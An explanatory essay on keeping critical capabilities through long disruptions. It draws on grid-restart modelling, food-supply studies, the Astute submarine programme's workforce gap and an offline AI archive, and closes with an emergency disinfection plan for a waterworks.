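Connecting a block of customers can make an island collapse if the block draws an unexpected amount of power. NESO assumes in its model that one block in twenty fails to connect. If failures are independent, an island that adds thirty blocks has a 21% chance of connecting them all without a failure. If one block in a hundred failed, the chance would be 74%. NESO estimates that the lower failure rate would cut the time needed to restore 60% of demand by 24%, and that connecting a block every ten minutes would cut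 it by about a third.

These figures come from a model. NESO describes demand after a national blackout as under-researched, since nobody knows how many people would switch everything on at once or how many factories would stay shut. The plan requires many sites to be able to restart after 72 hours without outside power, but full restoration may take 120 hours. A station that complies could still exhaust its reserves before engineers reach it on the fourth day, so the order of reconnection matters. When NESO drafted the framework, owners of 83% of contracted generating capacity had confirmed that they would meet the 72-hour requirement by the deadline.

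The five-day target is for restarting a grid, which mostly means restoring output. If an attack destroyed dozens of large transformers, the country would need workshops that could rebuild them, and five days would be far too optimistic for the areas the transformers had served.

### Buffers, and food when the power stays off

Planners should hold enough of every input to last through the interruption they expect. The hypothetical transformer workshops could get through ninety days with four more weeks of insulating paper and one more week of wages. They already have enough copper and oil, so buying more of either would waste money that could be spent on paper.

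Stocks are much less useful against a year-long interruption, because storing a year's supply of everything is rarely affordable. People then need another way to produce essentials. ALLFED, a research group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, has collected work on this problem.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how food supply depends on five kinds of infrastructure, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. The study found that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but that sharing food equitably might prevent famine. A high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electrical equipment over a wide area, could cause widespread famine if recovery took a year.

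The hopeful result depends on sharing food equitably, which is hard to coordinate. Someone has to know where the food is, move it and stop people from seizing it. A country could therefore have enough food for everyone and still have a famine. This is a strong reason to pay for communications and reserved fuel before buying a larger grain store.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) predicted lower yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of infrastructure. It assumes that electricity fails globally and most industry stops, so farmers would have trouble getting fertiliser, pesticides and fuel.

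In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) were much more optimistic about how people could respond. They estimated that methods that don't need industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. The two studies are compatible, because Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the damage to existing farming, while Cole and colleagues added ways to replace the lost production.

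But methods with enough capacity may still start producing too late. Suppose a country has four months of food and needs eight months to get the new methods working. Even if they then produce three times what it needs, it faces four months without food unless it rations its stocks or imports more. Planners should therefore ask how soon each method would start producing food and who already knows how to use it.

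*Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) considers water, sanitation, shelter, health care and transport, and concludes that nearly everyone's needs could be met in the short and medium term. Some of the methods may be improvised. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* describes a study by Williams and colleagues of cars modified to generate electricity for critical services by burning gas made from wood. A town that plans to rely on such cars would benefit from converting one now, because the first attempt will probably reveal a missing part.

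### What a gap cost Britain's submarine builders

Keeping a team in practice is expensive, but so is replacing one, as Britain found when it built the Astute class of nuclear-powered submarines. RAND's *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the Ministry of Defence, reports that employment at the Barrow-in-Furness shipyard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000 after the Cold War. Suppliers also left the industry, so most of the parts designers had hoped to reuse from older submarines were no longer available.

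In March 1997 the ministry signed a contract worth £2.4 billion for the first three boats. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

The yard had built surface ships during the gap, which kept some people employed. But a naval oil tanker is much simpler than a submarine, and its builders got little practice at fitting machinery into a cramped hull. The surface ships also competed with the Astute for the remaining designers.

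Different trades went without practice for different lengths of time. RAND writes that the Astute programme began several years after the yard delivered its last submarine of the previous class, but it also lists that boat as entering service in November 1999, more than two years after the Astute contract, so the gap is clearer when measured for each trade. Designers had last begun a new class almost 20 years before the Astute. The yard laid the keel of its last boat of the previous class in February 1993 and the keel of the Astute in January 2001, so it went nearly eight years without starting a hull. Its testers had gone about ten years without commissioning a nuclear submarine, and almost 17 without commissioning the first of a class.

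Foreign help got the programme moving again. From 2003 about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, worked on the project. About a dozen were in Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure link. They helped with the drawings and passed on newer building methods, and an Electric Boat employee eventually became project director. Without an ally that still built submarines, Britain would probably have taken much longer to recover.

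The gap accounts for only part of the £1.35 billion, because the ministry also made several other mistakes. It gave responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to 4. New design software added work, although managers had expected it to save time. The contract linked payments to how much pipe and cable the yard had installed, so workers fitted them before the design was finished and later had to rip some out. Negotiators had also pushed the price too low, cutting the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million.

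RAND doesn't divide the overrun among these causes. Attributing all of it to the dispersal of the workforce would overstate the cost of that dispersal, perhaps by a lot. RAND advises estimating what a gap will cost and including that in the decision, which neither the ministry nor the contractor did. RAND doesn't conclude that governments should always avoid gaps.

The programme's first boat left Barrow in November 2009. At the planned interval of 18 months, all seven would have left by the end of 2018. According to Scott's *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*, only five had left by February 2026, and the programme had cost more than £12 billion. A fire in 2024 made the last delivery date uncertain, so not all of the delay stems from the 1990s.

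### Paying people to stay in practice

A planner can reduce the cost by keeping only a core staff. RAND's *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* estimated that Britain needed about 200 people to preserve its ability to design submarines. Some specialities needed only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering needed about two dozen each.

The American navy faced a similar choice. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, compared keeping designers through a gap with letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later. In their model, the next design would be cheapest if Electric Boat kept about 800 designers and engineers, or if the rival Newport News yard kept about 1,050. The full RAND report puts the savings at 10% for Electric Boat and 36% for Newport News. If Electric Boat did nothing, a 15-year design would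 take about three years longer.

The difference between the two yards is a reason for caution. The results depend on assumptions about productivity, hiring and resignations. The yards also supplied much of the data, and they had an interest in the answer because they would receive the money.

The model also assumes that the navy will order another submarine. Spending 100 million to keep a team that would save 250 million on the next order is worthwhile only if the chance of that order is above 40%. For a capability with no likely customer, good records and a few paid apprenticeships may be better than keeping a team.

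Wages alone don't keep people skilled. Schank and colleagues suggested improving an existing submarine or designing new ones that the navy might never build, but doubted that either option would preserve skills as well as a real project. They preferred to start the next design early and spread it over 20 years. In the model, this reduced costs by a further 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News, though parts of the design could be obsolete before the first boat sailed.

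Steady orders are the simplest way to preserve production if the country can use what it buys. In 2025 Britain announced that it aimed to build a submarine every 18 months. An analyst told Breaking Defense (2025) that this would require significant investment in people and facilities at Barrow, so the government will have to pay to expand the shipyard before it benefits from steady production.

If money is short, the people to keep are those whose skills take longest to learn and exist nowhere else. RAND found that about a tenth of the technical skills required ten years of experience on the job. Few other industries employ specialists in making submarines quiet, so they are harder to replace than general electrical engineers.

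### Records that a newcomer can use

The older drawings at Barrow contained little detail, and experienced workers used their own judgement to decide how to build from them. Saving every drawing would still have left much of the method unrecorded. The new computer-made drawings included steps and processes, but they initially confused workers who were used to deciding these for themselves.

The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommends that submarine builders document past lessons, remember them and use them in later projects. It also warns that people need to understand the circumstances behind a lesson, because not every lesson applies everywhere. An instruction to keep a valve half open could be dangerous if nobody recorded that it referred to a pump the factory has since replaced.

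The easiest way to find gaps in the records is to have two people who have never done the job use them to make one acceptable batch. An expert watches and intervenes only to prevent injury or serious damage. The answer to every question the pair asks goes into the next version. A different pair then tries again, because the first pair now knows things that may still be missing from the records.

This test takes experts away from production and wastes some material. A planner can limit both by testing only the steps that are hardest to recover from, such as starting a furnace. Checking that the files exist takes much less work, but the old drawings at Barrow would have passed that check.

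### AI as a store of know-how

AI could make records much easier to use. A newcomer can describe a problem in ordinary words and get an answer drawn from several manuals, in a language they read. People can also download some models and run them offline, so they would not necessarily lose access if an AI company closed or the internet failed.

AI models would still need power and working chips. A small model can run on a laptop that draws less than 100 watts, which a few solar panels can supply. A server with eight data-centre chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, and very few places could replace a failed chip if trade had stopped. A sensible archive would therefore include a small model on several spare laptops, with the important instructions also on paper.

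Accuracy is a bigger problem, because a model can give a wrong temperature or quantity in the same confident tone as a right one. A newcomer restarting a chemical plant might miss a mistake that an expert could catch.

In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI. But they were already trained, and the AI didn't teach them how to handle the instrument. The trial is encouraging evidence that AI can assist people who already have some skill, but only weakly supports using it to replace a missing teacher.

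A planner could test this by dividing newcomers at random into three groups. One would get the written records, another the same records and an offline model, and the last an experienced tutor. The planner would compare how many people make an acceptable batch, how long they take and how many dangerous mistakes they make. After a few months, the same people should try again without help. If the AI group does nearly as well as the tutored group, the model is a useful reserve. If the AI group is faster but has more accidents, the planner should spend the money on tutors.

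Even a very good model can explain how hot glass should look, and perhaps judge a photograph of it, but workers would still need glass and practice. It also can't recover details that nobody recorded. It is probably most useful for interviewing experts before they retire, with questions about the steps they leave out.

### Rehearsing a restart

NESO tests the companies that would restart the grid. When it drafted its framework, it had completed 13 assessments and scheduled four more. Some covered only one part of a restart, such as connecting a generator to a live network, while one involved energising equipment at several voltages, restoring supplies and connecting a second generator.

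These tests are valuable, but passing them all doesn't guarantee that a national restart would work. Telephones may work only briefly after a blackout, and engineers in different companies would have to coordinate while tired and short of information. NESO therefore also plans a computer tool to help control-room staff choose what to reconnect, and blackout exercises, which would miss one of the most likely problems if everyone's mobile phone kept working.

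Generators also have to tell NESO how long they would take to restart if outside power returned after 12, 24, 36 or 72 hours. Factories could make similar estimates for shutdowns of a day, a month and a year. A sharp increase between two of the estimates would suggest when a factory would lose its ability to restart quickly and what might prevent that loss.

Rehearsals can damage equipment. In September 2007, three months after the launch of the submarine Astute, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran with metal grinding on metal. Engineers repaired the generators without cutting open the hull, but the damage delayed the boat further. A planner should have spare parts ready before a full-scale test and avoid testing every production line at once.

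### If a whole civilisation had to recover

Some researchers have asked how long recovery would take if the losses were so severe that no region could help another. Most estimates rely on how long people took to develop these capabilities originally:

| Stage | Approximate time | Data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to established farming | 2,000 years | Zeder's 2011 review of early farming in the Near East | The climate is suitable, and people know no more than the first farmers did |
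| Farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Wand and Hoyer's 2024 analysis of 23 regional histories | Survivors start without the writing, tools and institutions of the old society |
| Pre-industrial to industrial economy | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 | Industry develops again at the pace it did the first time |

These stages total 5,000 years, with a range of roughly 3,400 to 8,500 after allowing for uncertainty in each. The data describe how quickly societies developed, so using them as recovery times is an assumption. Survivors who kept wheat, metal tools and a few textbooks would have a large advantage over the first farmers, but they would find less coal and ore near the surface. The regional histories also cover only places that became complex.

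Evidence from actual setbacks gives shorter recovery times. Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to track populations over 30,000 years and found that most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse. However, the study measured population rather than what people could produce. Change can be much faster when outside knowledge is available. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in around fifty years, using technology that other countries had already developed.

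Simulations can look more precise than they are. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilisation that uses up its resources collapses, stays inactive for a set time and then restarts with part of its original resources. Depending on the scenario, the civilisation is active for 38% to 100% of the time.

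The lowest figure follows almost entirely from the inputs. In one scenario, a society has 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. The researchers set its recovery delay at 100 years and let it restart with 60 units, which last 24 years. Repeating that cycle for the rest of the millennium gives 384 active years, or 38%. With a 50-year delay, the figure would be 48%.

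Blanco and colleagues state that their recovery delays, which range from 0 to 100 years, are not based on observation. Their model is useful for comparing assumptions, and its results suggest that slower resource use and a better starting point after a collapse both matter a great deal. Planners can't use it to determine whether recovery would take 50 years or 100.

These estimates suggest that keeping a few regions able to teach the others could save centuries, which is a good reason to store seeds, tools and tested instructions in more than one country. They would not help much in deciding how many spare parts to buy.

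### A one-page plan for disinfecting water

This plan is for an imaginary waterworks that supplies clear groundwater to 100,000 people. It treats 15,000 cubic metres a day, or 150 litres per person. At a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, it uses 30 kilograms of chlorine a day. The works normally buys bleach, which loses strength in storage, but it can also make a weak bleach by passing electricity through salt water. Making a kilogram of chlorine this way takes roughly 3.5 kilograms of salt and 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

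The works would therefore use about 105 kilograms of salt and 150 kilowatt-hours a day. Pumping takes far more power, about 2,900 kilowatt-hours a day to lift the water 50 metres with pumps that are 70% efficient. A generator would burn roughly 900 litres of diesel a day to supply both.

| Step | Plan | Alternative | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Treat as urgent: stored bleach lasts three weeks | Tell people to boil water, if they have fuel | Less than 0.2 mg of chlorine per litre at the furthest tap |
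| Coordination | Radio link to the grid operator and hospital; reserved diesel; a month's wages in cash | Written promises from the council | Nobody answers the radio in a weekly test |
| Buffer | 9.5 tonnes of dry salt (90 days); 9,000 litres of diesel (10 days); two spare sets of electrodes | More bleach, replaced regularly | Damp salt, old fuel or missing spares |
| Team | Twelve trained operators, of whom four can run the works; each makes a batch every month | An agreement to borrow operators from the next town | Fewer than eight in practice |
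| Records | Printed instructions; two newcomers make a batch from them each year under supervision | An extra apprentice | The newcomers need help, or the batch is too weak |
| Rehearsal | Run for 24 hours twice a year without mains power or deliveries, with normal supplies ready | Test the generator and bleach equipment separately | Safe water takes more than four hours to return |

The main costs are the bleach-making equipment, the diesel tank and the operators' time. Salt is cheap and keeps almost indefinitely if it stays dry. A waterworks that takes muddy river water would need a separate plan for the chemicals that remove the mud, because chlorine disinfects dirty water poorly.

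If deliveries stopped for good, diesel would run out first, after ten days, so the works needs to be among the first sites reconnected when the grid restarts. Reducing water use to 50 litres per person would make the diesel last about a month, provided that leaks didn't offset the savings. The salt would last 90 days, or about nine months at the lower rate. With grid power and more salt, the works could run until its electrodes wore out. If each set lasts five years, the set in use and two spares would give the town about fifteen years to find a new supplier or learn to make its own.
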